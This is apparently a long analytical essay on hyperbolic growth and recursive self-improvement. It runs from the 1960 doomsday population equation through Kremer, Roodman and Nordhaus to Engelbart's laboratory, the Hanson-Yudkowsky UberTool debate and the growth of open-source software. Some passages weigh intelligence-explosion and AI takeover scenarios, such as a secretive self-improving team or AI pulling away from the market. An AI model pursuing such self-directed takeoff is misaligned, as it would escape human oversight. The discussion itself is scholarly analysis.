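Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, checked the idea against world population in *Doomsday*, a paper in the journal *Science* in 1960. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population down. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, compete until their number levels off. The three engineers suggested that people might be different, because they can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at keeping its members alive. In their model the growth rate rises with the number of people, N:

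$$\frac{dN}{dt} = aN^{1+1/k}$$

They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found that a k of about 0.99 fitted best. The exponent on N is then about 2.01, which is almost exactly the power law with r = 2. With t as the calendar year, the fitted curve is

$$N = \frac{179 \text{ billion}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

The formula's denominator reaches zero on Friday, 13 November 2026, with a margin of five and a half years either way. Each time the years remaining until that date halve, the population roughly doubles. The formula's typical error across the 24 estimates was about 7 percent. The engineers calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years from the evidence of his time, and Napoleon to within 30.

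Von Foerster and his co-authors did not expect the population to become infinite. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe the human race would get that far. The paper proposed cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family.

The table compares the formula with the actual population. Kremer compiled the actual figures up to 1990 for *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993).

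| Date | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2022 | About 40 | 8.0 |
| 13 November 2026 | Infinite | 8.3 |

For three decades the real population stayed ahead of the formula. In the 1970s and 1980s the formula predicted population better than many demographers did, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). In 1987 *Science* printed a response to the paper titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", which appears in a list of responses kept by Stuart Umpleby. The population fell behind the curve around 1993, after which the gap widened very quickly. For one year before doomsday, the formula gave a population of 179 billion.

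### How falling birth rates broke the loop

The population growth rate began falling long before the total fell behind von Foerster's projection. It peaked at about 2.3 percent a year in 1963 and has since fallen to 0.9 percent, according to Our World in Data's *Two centuries of rapid global population growth will come to an end* (2023). The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told *Popular Science* that von Foerster described the pattern of growth correctly just as it stopped holding.

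In the same article, Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), the demographer Dean Spears explains what the formula left out. The population boomed because sanitation, better nutrition and the germ theory of disease kept more children alive, not because of larger families. Death rates can fall only so far, and once most children survive, parents tend to have fewer of them. Women worldwide had an average of four children in the mid-1970s and now have about 2.2, according to WNOZ's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*, a German news report. The population is still growing mainly because the large generations born earlier are now having children. In 2025 there were 132 million births and 63 million deaths.

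The United Nations expects the world's population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s, but the peak may come sooner. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimate that global fertility probably fell below the replacement rate by 2026, in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). They fitted a model to 236 countries and found that the country-specific trend was downward in 219 and levelling off in none. They expect population to peak in 2056, according to Aris (2026) in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. The two economists know of no economic mechanism that would bring fertility back up to 2.1 children per woman.

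Von Foerster and his co-authors assumed that only deliberate control could stop population growth from accelerating. China and India tried coercion, but Spears thinks birth rates would probably have fallen without it.

The formula would have failed soon anyway. By 2002 it required growth of 4 percent a year, about as fast as births alone have ever made any country grow. By 2016 it required 9 percent, more than human biology allows. Each cycle of the feedback between population and invention takes two or three decades, because children have to grow up before they can farm, invent or have children. Once the doubling time approaches that length, growth has to stop accelerating, however many children people want.

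### Kremer's million years

Spears also says there was never any reason to expect growth to keep accelerating. That seems right about the twentieth century, when medicine gave the population a one-time boost, but it does not explain why growth had been speeding up for thousands of years before modern medicine. Kremer offered an explanation based on two assumptions.

His first assumption is about ideas. A plough costs the same to invent whether a thousand people use it or a billion, and economists call such goods nonrival. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, a population twice as large makes twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. Writing A for technology, p for population and g for each person's research productivity, Kremer gets

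$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = gp$$

The second assumption comes from Thomas Malthus. For most of history, when people had more than they needed to live, more of their children survived, until the extra mouths brought income back down. Population was therefore as large as technology allowed. If better technology always turns into more people, then population grows in proportion to technology's growth, and

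$$\frac{1}{p}\frac{dp}{dt} = \frac{g}{1-\alpha}\,p$$

where 1 − α is the share of output that goes to land. The growth rate of population is proportional to its size, which is the power law with r = 2 again, this time with a reason behind it.

Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years. The population grew less than 0.00073 percent a year between 200,000 BC and 10,000 BC, 0.037 percent a year from then until the year 1, and 0.073 percent a year from then until 1600. Over the whole series, each additional billion people was associated with roughly half a percentage point more annual growth. If technology had advanced at a pace unrelated to population, larger populations should have grown no faster than smaller ones. Kremer could firmly reject that hypothesis.

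His 1993 model also explains why the acceleration ended, once he drops the simplification that population adjusts instantly. People can only have children so fast, so when technology advances faster than the population can catch up, income per person rises. Kremer adds that fertility falls as income rises once people are rich enough. The population dropped below the doomsday curve in 1993, and his model shows how technological progress that once sped up population growth can end up slowing it without famine or collapse.

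### Regions cut off by the sea

The correlation between population and technology over human history is weak evidence that population drives invention, because something else might have caused both to rise. Kremer partly avoids this problem by comparing regions that were isolated from each other. When the ice melted around 10,000 BC, the rising sea covered land bridges and divided humanity into groups that started with similar technology and had almost no contact until about 1500. If population drives invention, technology should have advanced the most in the regions with the most land, and so the most people.

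| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km², about 1500 | Kremer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The ranking in technology was the same. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, though less technology than the Old World. Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost their ancestors' ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania, died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. In a small enough group, knowledge can disappear faster than people replace it, and the feedback loop between population and technology then runs in reverse.

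If technology had nothing to do with initial population, the four inhabited regions would have a one in 24 chance of ranking in order of land area, or one in 120 with Flinders Island included. This is good evidence for so few cases, but the regions differed in more than size. The Old World, for example, also had more plants and animals that people could domesticate. Kremer's calibration puts the density of the Americas at less than a sixth of the real figure, which he attributes partly to the date and completeness of their isolation and partly to the crudeness of the model. The comparison supports the claim that more people produce faster technological change, but it is much weaker evidence for the exact exponent, which determines whether growth runs away.

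### Roodman's model of world output

Since about 1800, much of the gain from new technology has gone into higher incomes instead of more people, so world output accelerated even more than population did. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) found that output rose roughly with the square of population up to 1973, because the number of people and what each produced beyond subsistence were both growing hyperbolically.

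David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a study for the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy, covers economic output from 10,000 BC to 2019. Earlier models fitted a smooth curve to history. Roodman added random shocks, representing events such as plagues and strokes of luck, so each run of his model produces a different history. In a sample of twenty runs, one simulated economy takes off by 3000 BC, while others still have not by AD 5000.

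He had hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible rather than inevitable. But starting from 2019, the fitted model gives odds of about one in 10⁶⁹ that output never explodes. The median date for the explosion is 2047, with a range of 16 years either way. Ten years before that date, world output would be about $500 trillion in 1990 dollars, up from $74 trillion in 2019, which implies average growth of 11 percent a year. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, published in 2000, had put the singularity in both population and economic growth at 2052, give or take ten years.

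Roodman does not take the infinity literally, and he tested his model by fitting it only to the data before each date and comparing its forecast with the next figure. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the model's predicted range, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also surprisingly high. All the figures since 1990 were surprisingly low. Output doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average of 3.7 percent growth a year, while the model's median forecast for 2020 was 7 percent. The industrial revolution was therefore a larger break from earlier growth than the model predicts, and recent growth has been steadier than it predicts.

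Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), the technical paper behind the model, notes that the infinities disappear if the model also tracks natural resources. An explosion can then turn into a collapse. Roodman's 2026 revision keeps the median of 2047 and concludes, more modestly, that standard growth theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth. This is a useful correction to the habit of treating growth of 2 or 3 percent a year as the natural state of an economy. But the 2047 forecast depends on the feedback between output and innovation being as strong now as it was when extra output still led to a larger population.

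### The quality of the ancient data

Nobody counted the world's population in 5000 BC, so Kremer and Roodman both rely heavily on estimates from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. McEvedy and Jones used Roman and Chinese censuses where they could, and archaeology for anything before 200 BC. They admit, in a passage that Roodman quotes, that they occasionally guessed.

Estimates of early populations are very uncertain. The atlas gives 7 million people for 4000 BC, while Edward Deevey's 1960 estimates, which Kremer reprints, give 86.5 million. For the year 1, the atlas gives 170 million and John Durand's estimates give about 300 million.

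Kremer replies that random errors in the population estimates should bias the data against his result. If an estimate for one date is too low, growth over the following period looks too high, so small populations appear to grow fast, which is the opposite of what he finds. He also gets similar results from the other data sets. Ancient growth rates may be wrong by a large percentage, but they were so close to zero that the error hardly affects a regression that also includes the twentieth century.

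These replies show that growth is much faster now than it was in the Stone Age, which few people doubt, but not how it changed in between. Ben Garfinkel, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), argued that the early data are too poor to distinguish steady acceleration from a few jumps, such as those brought by farming and industry, with roughly constant growth between them. The difference matters because only steady acceleration suggests that the size of the population or economy was itself driving growth. The economic series adds little evidence, because until 1800 it mostly reflects the same guesses about population. Roodman's first data point, for example, is 4 million people multiplied by $400 each.

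### Research that gets harder

Even if rising output no longer leads people to have more children, the loop might continue, because a richer society can educate more of its people and pay more of them to do research. In his essay *1960*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) describes the hyperbolic growth of the past as a cycle that ended when population growth slowed. In his account, the machinery of the industrial revolution was a potential substitute for the missing people, but turning money into researchers remained slow.

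Research progress also takes more effort than it used to. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) measured research productivity by comparing research effort with the rate of improvement. In their best-known case, computer chips, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but by 2014 each doubling took 18 times as much research effort as in 1971. Thorstad cites similar figures from other researchers for medicine, where a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.

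The chip figures are weaker evidence against a runaway than they first appear. The transistor count doubled about 21 times from 1971 to 2014, so an eighteenfold rise in effort means that each doubling took only about 14 percent more effort than the one before. If each doubling had also doubled the number of chip designers, the loop would have accelerated easily. It did not, because better chips do not produce more chip designers. Companies had to find the extra people elsewhere, and the runaway test counts them as outside input.

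The numbers are much worse for the economy as a whole. Bloom and colleagues found that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. At 2 percent growth, income doubles every 35 years, and in that time the required research effort rises more than sixfold. No country's research effort grows that much faster than its income for long. In Jones's equation, steady growth depends on a growing number of researchers. A shrinking population can supply them only by sending a larger share of its people into research, and that share cannot exceed 100 percent.

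### Science as a self-improving system

In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, used the slow pace of science to argue against an intelligence explosion. He pointed out that recursively self-improving systems already exist, and that science is the closest thing we have to a self-improving AI. Scientists build instruments, computers and software, and use them to do better science. If this feedback caused explosions, scientific progress should have accelerated dramatically long ago. Yet Chollet argued that it has been roughly linear, even though the number of researchers has grown exponentially. He judged, for instance, that physics advanced no further between 1950 and 2000 than in the half-century before.

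He blamed the same two factors that slow progress in Jones's equation, the growing difficulty of finding new ideas and the crowding of research fields. As knowledge accumulates, he added, each new researcher needs longer training and then works on a narrower topic. He concluded that any self-improving system will run into similar bottlenecks, because its surroundings do not improve along with it.

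Chollet also held that most human intelligence is outside the brain, in language, books and institutions. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made a similar argument in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* (2021), an essay in *The New Yorker*. He doubts that a person or a machine can use its intelligence to make itself more intelligent, but he accepts recursive self-improvement as a description of civilisation. People born ten thousand years ago could learn as well as people born today, but they lacked the inventions made since then, some of which help people to think. For example, long division is far easier in Arabic numerals than in Roman ones, so someone who learns Arabic numerals can do sums that a more gifted Roman could not.

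Chiang also argues that a single computer as intelligent as an average person would not start an intelligence explosion. Only one person in several thousand earns a doctorate in physics, so it might take thousands of such computers to get one physicist, and the Manhattan Project drew on the combined populations of the United States and Europe. This is a strong argument against the idea that a lone program could start an explosion. It is weaker against a company that could train one program to be a capable physicist and then copy it, since the company would need to find the rare talent only once.

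Yudkowsky's *A Reply to Francois Chollet on Intelligence Explosion* (2017) relies largely on the difference between humans and chimpanzees. If intelligence depended mostly on surroundings, a chimpanzee raised in a city should be able to take part in civilisation, but it cannot. Human brains are built on much the same plan as those of other apes, yet that limited biological difference let humans, but not chimpanzees, reach the moon. Humans differ little from one another by comparison, so the modest careers of many people with very high IQs are weak evidence about minds that differ more from ours.

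This is a good answer to the claim that brains hardly matter, but only a partial answer to the argument from science. It shows that a better brain can make an enormous difference, but not that better brains would keep producing better brains. A more direct reply is that science has improved nearly everything scientists use except their own brains, and a loop that improves every part except one will slow to the speed of that part. The steady progress Chollet describes is therefore what one would expect from a system with a fixed human component, and is weak evidence about a system in which that component also improves.

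Chollet's measurement is also open to question, because there is no agreed unit for how much physics advanced in fifty years. If historians' sense of importance is logarithmic, as chess ratings are, then what feels like linear progress could be exponential. Bloom and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring countable things, and they still find that effort has to grow quickly to keep improvement steady. So Chollet's bottlenecks are real, but his essay does not show that every self-improving system must have them to the same degree.

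### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus modelled an economy in which computing becomes steadily cheaper, and looked for signs of accelerating growth in national statistics. In the model, whether growth takes off depends on how easily cheap computing and capital can replace human labour. If they can replace it easily, they come to dominate the economy, and its growth rises towards their own rapid rate. If people remain necessary for important tasks, spending shifts towards the work people still do, and slow growth there limits growth overall. For concreteness, Nordhaus set the threshold for a singularity at growth of 20 percent a year, at which an economy doubles in less than four years.

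Well before a take-off reaches the threshold, productivity growth should speed up, capital should receive a rising share of income, and information technology should make up a growing part of the capital stock. Nordhaus found that capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital were both rising in the United States. But productivity growth was not speeding up, and most of his tests were negative. He concluded that a singularity was not near.

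American figures for late 2026 are also mixed. Axios reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) that the economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter, partly because of investment in AI. That is fast for a rich country, but it is about a fifth of Nordhaus's threshold, and a single quarter can be a fluke. Productivity is a better indicator, and it is not accelerating. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) that output per hour rose by 2.1 percent over the year, near the bottom of its range for the past two years.

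*Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that employee pay and benefits came to 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the quarter, and that 2026 may be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Nordhaus's model predicts a shift of income from labor to capital, but labor's share can also fall because companies gain market power or because profits are temporarily high. National accounts would also be slow to show runaway growth that began inside one industry. The figures are evidence against an economic singularity already being under way, but they are little help in judging whether one could begin.

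### Civilisation against the three tests

The clearest result comes from the runaway test, which civilisation probably passed for a long period but does not pass today. If the population estimates are even roughly right, humanity's gains shortened the time to its next gains for most of the past ten thousand years, and the people who made those gains were products of the same process. It is uncertain whether the acceleration was steady or came in a few jumps. Population growth stopped accelerating in the 1960s. World output has grown more slowly since 1990 than continued acceleration would require, and research now needs ever more people to keep the same pace.

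The superhuman test is harder to apply. Humanity as a whole knows far more than any individual and can do things no individual could, such as build a particle accelerator or run a vaccine programme. But when a problem calls for a deep new idea, the idea usually comes from one person or a small group, and the rest of humanity does not combine into a mind that would have found it sooner. Chiang's Roman numerals suggest a partial exception, since civilisation does expand what an ordinary person can think. However, the people who use its best tools are also the ablest people, so the standard for counting as superhuman rises too. Civilisation is superhuman in the breadth of its work but not in its depth, so it does not meet Good's definition.

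The doomsday equation is a weak example of a breakdown in prediction. It had fit two thousand years of population growth and stopped working within a generation, but only that forecast failed. Demographers at the time called it absurd, and the United Nations has a good record of projecting population since. The industrial revolution is a better example. In 1798, Malthus published his theory that population growth would always bring wages back towards subsistence, shortly before it stopped being true. Nobody using the theory could have foreseen the world of 1900. That was arguably a breakdown in the best available model of human affairs, though it unfolded over a century and people had time to develop new models.

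So faster-than-exponential growth has already happened without any intelligence greater than a human's. Vinge would not have called it a singularity. He set aside von Neumann's remark because it seemed to be about normal progress, which had taken humanity from the first farms to the computer without producing a superhuman mind.

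## Engelbart's laboratory: people building tools to build better tools

A civilisation takes decades to complete one improvement loop, but a small team that builds tools for its own use might take only months. Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California, ran a laboratory on that principle in the 1960s and 1970s. It first showed the public the computer mouse, and an economist later used the laboratory's failure as evidence against an intelligence explosion.

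### The 1962 plan

In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report for the US Air Force, Engelbart (1962) argued that native intelligence seldom limits people who work on hard problems. Their effectiveness also depends on their artifacts, language, methods and training, and engineers could redesign all four. He thought the gains could match the progress in personal travel since horses and sailing boats. He also thought people could start without waiting for science to understand the mind or for computers to become more intelligent.

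In a shorter version, *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963), Engelbart illustrated how one tool could lead to others. He imagined a typewriter with a pencil-shaped reader. The user would sweep the reader along a typed line, and the machine would retype it wherever the user wanted, like cut and paste on paper. Easier redrafting would let a writer handle more complex sets of ideas and keep better files, which would make more complicated working methods practical. He expected a "reverberating chain" of such changes.

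Engelbart recommended starting with computer programmers, partly because the research needed a lot of programming. The researchers would be "developing better tools for a class to which they themselves belong". A group of four to six people would work on improving their own effectiveness. They would first build quick, rough tools to help them build the harder ones. Later, another group would adapt the results for outsiders while the original group went on "lifting itself by the bootstraps".

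The report describes a fictional demonstration in which three people working together on the imagined system are perhaps ten times as effective as three similar people without it. The figure was a hope, since the system did not exist yet.

### Improving how improvement is done

Engelbart spent the rest of his career refining this strategy. The Doug Engelbart Institute, in *The ABCs of Organizational Improvement*, describes the three levels of activity he eventually settled on:

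- A is the organisation's ordinary work, such as building an aircraft.
- B is improving how it does A, for example by adopting a new design tool.
- C is improving how it does B, for example by finding a better way to choose and try out new tools.

The institute says that attention to C can move an organisation from incremental to exponential improvement, but having the three levels is not enough. Suppose C work adds the same amount to B's ability every year, and A improves each year in proportion to B's ability. A then grows with the square of time, so its percentage growth keeps falling. Exponential growth, which still falls short of the runaway test, needs a closed loop in which better tools for A and B also speed up C. Engelbart sought this by working on skills that all three levels use, such as learning from feedback, so that one gain would help all of them.

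### NLS and the 1968 demonstration

The Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, began funding the project in 1963, and NASA followed a year later. The main product was the oN-Line System, or NLS. *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory* (2002) recounts that the laboratory equipped its own staff first, to speed up work on more sophisticated tools. According to the Doug Engelbart Institute, everyone on the team, including designers and project managers, worked the new way. The programmers wrote NLS in special-purpose languages, using a program for building compilers, so they relied on tools for making tools from the start.

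On 9 December 1968, Engelbart demonstrated NLS for 90 minutes to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. He edited text on a screen with a mouse, followed links between documents and worked with colleagues who appeared by video from the laboratory 30 miles away. At the time, most computer users handed in a job and came back later for the printout.

The decline began soon afterwards. From 1970 several researchers left for Xerox's new research centre in Palo Alto, some because they wanted personal computers while Engelbart wanted shared ones on a network. Congress restricted military funding of non-military research, and money from ARPA and NASA shrank in the early 1970s. NLS was also hard to learn, with cryptic commands and a one-handed keyset that required users to memorise a five-bit code for each character. SRI's *Knowledge Workshop Development* (1976) records that by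 1974 the laboratory was offering NLS to outsiders by subscription. In 1977 SRI sold the system to Tymshare, a computer services company with little interest in further research, and Engelbart moved to the company too.

### Hanson's UberTool

The economist Robin Hanson brought up this history in a 2008 exchange of blog posts with Yudkowsky, later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). He began with an imaginary company to discuss how some tools help people improve other tools. This help can run in a circle, with A improving B, B improving C and C improving A. If the circle is short and the help is strong, the whole set may improve very quickly. Hanson thought such bursts usually end soon, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the world economy's growth rate.

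In Hanson's example, UberTool Corp tells investors that it has found such a set of tools. It plans to sell a few minor patents, keep the important improvements to itself and use them to make its tool developers more productive. It will emerge only when its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince a venture capitalist that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

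Of the people Hanson knew of, Engelbart had come closest to trying UberTool's plan. Engelbart never suggested that his team might take over the world, but he recognised early that computer tools could improve one another, knew in detail what those tools would look like, and led a skilled team for years. Yet the team displaced almost nothing, and its tools did not seem to make it radically productive even at improving its tools. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software in advance would have changed much. He argued that most tools need "thousands of small insights" that accumulate across a large community of builders and users, and that a few key insights are not enough. He then asked why anyone who would not expect UberTool to take over the world should expect a small team of AI minds to do so by improving itself.

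The mouse pointer is a good example of a small insight. Engelbart's pointed straight up. Xerox's engineers tilted it to the left because an upright arrow was hard to make out on their low-resolution screen, and it has stayed that way since.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart would have failed if he had followed the UberTool plan, but for a different reason. His post "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive" again compared a series of improvements to a nuclear chain reaction. The series dies out if k, the average number of further improvements that each improvement sets off, is below 1.

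Yudkowsky thought k was far below 1 for Engelbart's tools because they left their designers' brains unchanged. If every click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point, he wrote, "we would have had a situation on our hands". Suppose Engelbart expected cut and paste to make writers 20 percent more productive, but had overestimated tenfold how much of the work of writing goes into struggling with the typewriter. The real gain would be 2 percent. Coming up with good sentences and arguments would be as hard as before, and so would thinking of the next tool. Yudkowsky compared this to a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, optimising its own code. It may become 50 percent faster, but only once, because speed does not make it better at finding optimisations.

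Hanson objected that office workers with modern computers must be far more than 10 percent more productive than those of 1950. Yudkowsky replied that office work was the wrong measure, because only the part of a gain that goes into making better tools can compound. He doubted that computer science would be much less advanced if nobody had invented the mouse.

A small team also does little of the work that its progress depends on. If it does only 1 percent of that work, a 50 percent improvement in its own output speeds up the whole by half a percent. Yudkowsky imagines a 50 percent gain that leads to a further 10 percent and then 1 percent. These compound to about 67 percent, which is too little to overtake an outside world with a thousand times as many brains.

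The percentages are all invented, and Yudkowsky admits to inferring much that is not stated in the one Engelbart paper he relies on. His argument still seems right about the kind of tool Engelbart built. It is also compatible with Hanson's explanation of why the laboratory's tools stayed rough, since Yudkowsky argues that even polished tools would not have set off runaway improvement. Computing since then fits both accounts. A large community did turn Engelbart's ideas into tools that billions of people use, but chip designers who had those tools still needed ever more colleagues to keep chips improving at the same pace.

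Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about AI. Hanson's argument depends on small insights, but it doesn't require them to come from people. An AI system that could do the work of thousands of engineers might supply them itself, and Yudkowsky says an UberTool that was itself a mind would be "a different story". Engelbart's laboratory had no such system, so its failure isn't evidence about what one could do.

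### How much one laboratory can show

If someone gave a team like Engelbart's a one in a hundred chance of taking off, its failure should barely change that estimate. The failure is strong evidence only against the view that such a team was likely to succeed.

The team also never tried Hanson's UberTool plan, which called for keeping the work secret. Instead, the team published its work, demonstrated it to the profession and rented it out. It made little money from its inventions. By Engelbart's account, SRI licensed the mouse to Apple for about $40,000. Runaway improvement should in theory pay for itself, so the lack of money could mean that the tools were not good enough, but it could equally mean that nobody tried to sell them properly.

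Engelbart's research plan was not designed to detect runaway improvement. He asked only for enough formal method to tell whether an improvement had occurred and which of two innovations was worth more, and he thought real gains would be obvious within about a year. This approach could show that the team was getting better, but not whether each improvement was arriving sooner than the last. Hanson's statement that the tools did not make the team radically productive is also an impression, though the team's later history makes it plausible.

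### Hall's case for trading

Even a team with excellent tools might do better to sell its services and buy improvements from others. J. Storrs Hall, a writer on AI and nanotechnology, made this argument about AI in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3* (2009). He considered a single program about as capable as one person:

1. He estimated that 30,000 people in the United States worked in fields related to cognitive science, and assumed that together they improved AI as fast as chips were improving. His figures imply about 60 percent a year, or 0.002 percent for each researcher.
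2. The program has to earn its keep, so it can put perhaps 10 percent of its resources into research. Working alone, it would improve itself by 0.0002 percent a year.
3. If it worked as an accountant instead and spent its earnings on new hardware, it would benefit from the whole industry's progress.
4. It could not simply wait until it was large enough to go it alone, because cheap AI would speed up everyone else's research as well.

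The result barely depends on the estimates. Even if the program spent all its time on itself and the field needed only 300 researchers, it would improve by just 0.2 percent a year.

Engelbart's laboratory did roughly what Hall advises, buying its computers and concentrating on software. Its first machine served one user at a time, while the one it acquired in 1968 could support 16 workstations, and NLS contributed nothing to that improvement. But relying on suppliers also makes a runaway harder to achieve. As Yudkowsky points out, a company cannot use its private methods to improve what its suppliers make. Buying more therefore speeds up the company's progress but reduces the share that comes from its own work.

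Hall's argument depends on two assumptions that are weaker than his arithmetic. He credits an AI with the research ability of one person, partly because programming assistants had not yet made human programmers drastically more productive, which was true in 2009 but no longer is. He also assumes that the market sells something better than the program could make itself. This holds for a program that starts level with everyone else, but UberTool is supposed to be ahead of the market and to keep its methods secret, so nobody else would have anything better to sell it. His argument shows that an ordinary competitor would fall behind by working alone, but it doesn't rule out a leader pulling away.

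He also estimates an upper limit on self-improvement by imagining that all 30,000 researchers are replaced by AI copies and their salaries go to renting computers. As computing gets cheaper and the software improves, research capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, reaching the equivalent of 5 billion people in a decade. This growth is extremely fast, but it fails the runaway test because the doubling time stays at seven months.

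The doubling time stays constant only because Hall assumes that 5 billion researchers would improve the software no faster than 30,000 did. Elsewhere in the essay, he assumes that each researcher contributes a fixed amount and expects more researchers to make faster progress. If software improved in proportion to the number of researchers, while computing kept getting cheaper at the old rate, his model would reach infinity in about 14 months. Harder problems would slow the growth, perhaps by a great deal, but Hall's figure is not an upper limit.

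### Applying the tests

The laboratory does not pass the superhuman test. It excelled at one kind of engineering, and nothing suggests that NLS users far surpassed the most capable people in intellectual work generally. Engelbart did say that his staff had to explain some of their inventions to him before he could understand them, so the laboratory was a collective system that produced results no member could have produced alone. It was also the kind of intelligence amplification that Vinge later recommended.

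The laboratory probably fails the runaway test too. The funding cuts do not prove this, because the test allows a system to depend on a steady supply from outside, and the laboratory's supply fell. Its growth from 1963 to 1968 is better evidence. The added money, people and better computers all came from outside, and NLS could make programmers faster but not produce more of them. Even a clear acceleration in the laboratory's output during those years would therefore not have counted as its own.

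Engelbart's forecasts held up well. His 1962 report describes an architect who designs a building on a screen, views it from the road above and has the computer check whether a window will dazzle drivers on midsummer mornings. Architects now do all this with ordinary software.

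## Open-source software

Hanson thought that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, and Engelbart had only a small team. Open-source software has had such a community for decades. A program is open source if its licence lets anyone read the code, run it, change it and pass it on. Volunteers and company employees worldwide have used that freedom to build web browsers, databases and the Linux kernel, the core part of an operating system that shares out a computer's processor and memory.

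Open-source software looks like a self-improving system because its programmers mostly use open-source tools. These include editors, compilers (some of which compile themselves) and version-control systems, which record every change and let people who have never met merge their work. In 2005 the Linux kernel's programmers needed a new version-control system, so Linus Torvalds, who had started Linux, wrote Git. Programmers now use Git for most software projects, including the development of Git itself.

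### The 2005 essay

In September of that year, an unsigned blog post called *The Open Source Singularity* (2005) proposed that this loop could lead to a singularity. The blogger, who had also sketched ideas for new programming tools, argued roughly as follows:

1. If people can use a technology to improve that same technology, progress will eventually accelerate until the technology is as good as it can be.
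2. The technology that matters most is intelligence, because people's ability to invent things depends on it. Writing, printing and computers already add to human intelligence.
3. In the very short term, the best opportunity for self-improvement is for people and computers to modify software, including the software people use to write software.
4. Only the owner can modify proprietary software, but anyone can modify, combine and redistribute open-source software. It therefore picks up improvements from more people and reaches more users sooner.
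5. So an "open-source singularity" may happen before any other kind.

The blogger thought this could happen before software became more intelligent than people, with ordinary, unmodified people "forming part of some super-human intelligence". The blogger advised writing software that makes open-source software easier to write, and expected Ruby on Rails, a fashionable new toolkit for building websites, to do more to bring the singularity closer than any ambitious AI project.

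The blogger admitted that proprietary software has more money behind it, because its owners can charge for it, but argued that money will matter less and less as better tools make each further improvement cheaper. This is the weakest part of the argument. Better tools do make a given improvement cheaper, but the easy improvements run out, and in computer chips the growing difficulty outweighed the better tools. In terms of the power law, the blogger assumes an exponent above 1 without giving a reason. An open licence lets improvements spread quickly and lets more people work on the next one, but it does not make the next one easier to find.

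The blogger also defined a singularity by feedback alone, treating superhuman intelligence as a likely result rather than a condition. In a conference talk that same month, Vinge (2005, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*) described the essential change as the development of creativity and intellect beyond those of present-day humans. A community that wrote ordinary software ever faster would meet the blogger's definition but not Vinge's.

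### Code and contributors up to 2020

If the essay was right, growth in open source should have sped up. In *The Total Growth of Open Source*, Deshpande and Riehle (2008) measured this growth from 1995 to 2006 using the commit records of 5,122 popular projects. A commit is a set of changes that a programmer saves to a project. The total amount of code and the number of projects both doubled about every 14 months.

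Individual projects grew much more slowly. Most of the earlier studies Deshpande and Riehle cite found that a project's code grew linearly or quadratically, and several found that the Linux kernel grew faster than linearly. Quadratic growth is the power law with r = 0.5, so percentage growth keeps falling. Open source as a whole grew exponentially because people kept starting new projects.

A constant doubling time is not enough to pass the runaway test. The sample probably also exaggerates the growth, because it consists of projects that were popular in 2007. It omits many that were popular in the 1990s and then faded, so it understates how much open-source software there was in the early years.

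The exponential growth did not last, according to *A Replication Study on Measuring the Growth of Open Source* (Dorner, Capraro and colleagues, 2020). The revised version uses a later edition of the same database, covering 172,833 projects up to the end of 2020. Code, commits and contributors all grew exponentially until about 2009, peaked in early 2013 and then declined. By the end of 2020, programmers were adding code at about the same rate as in 2005.

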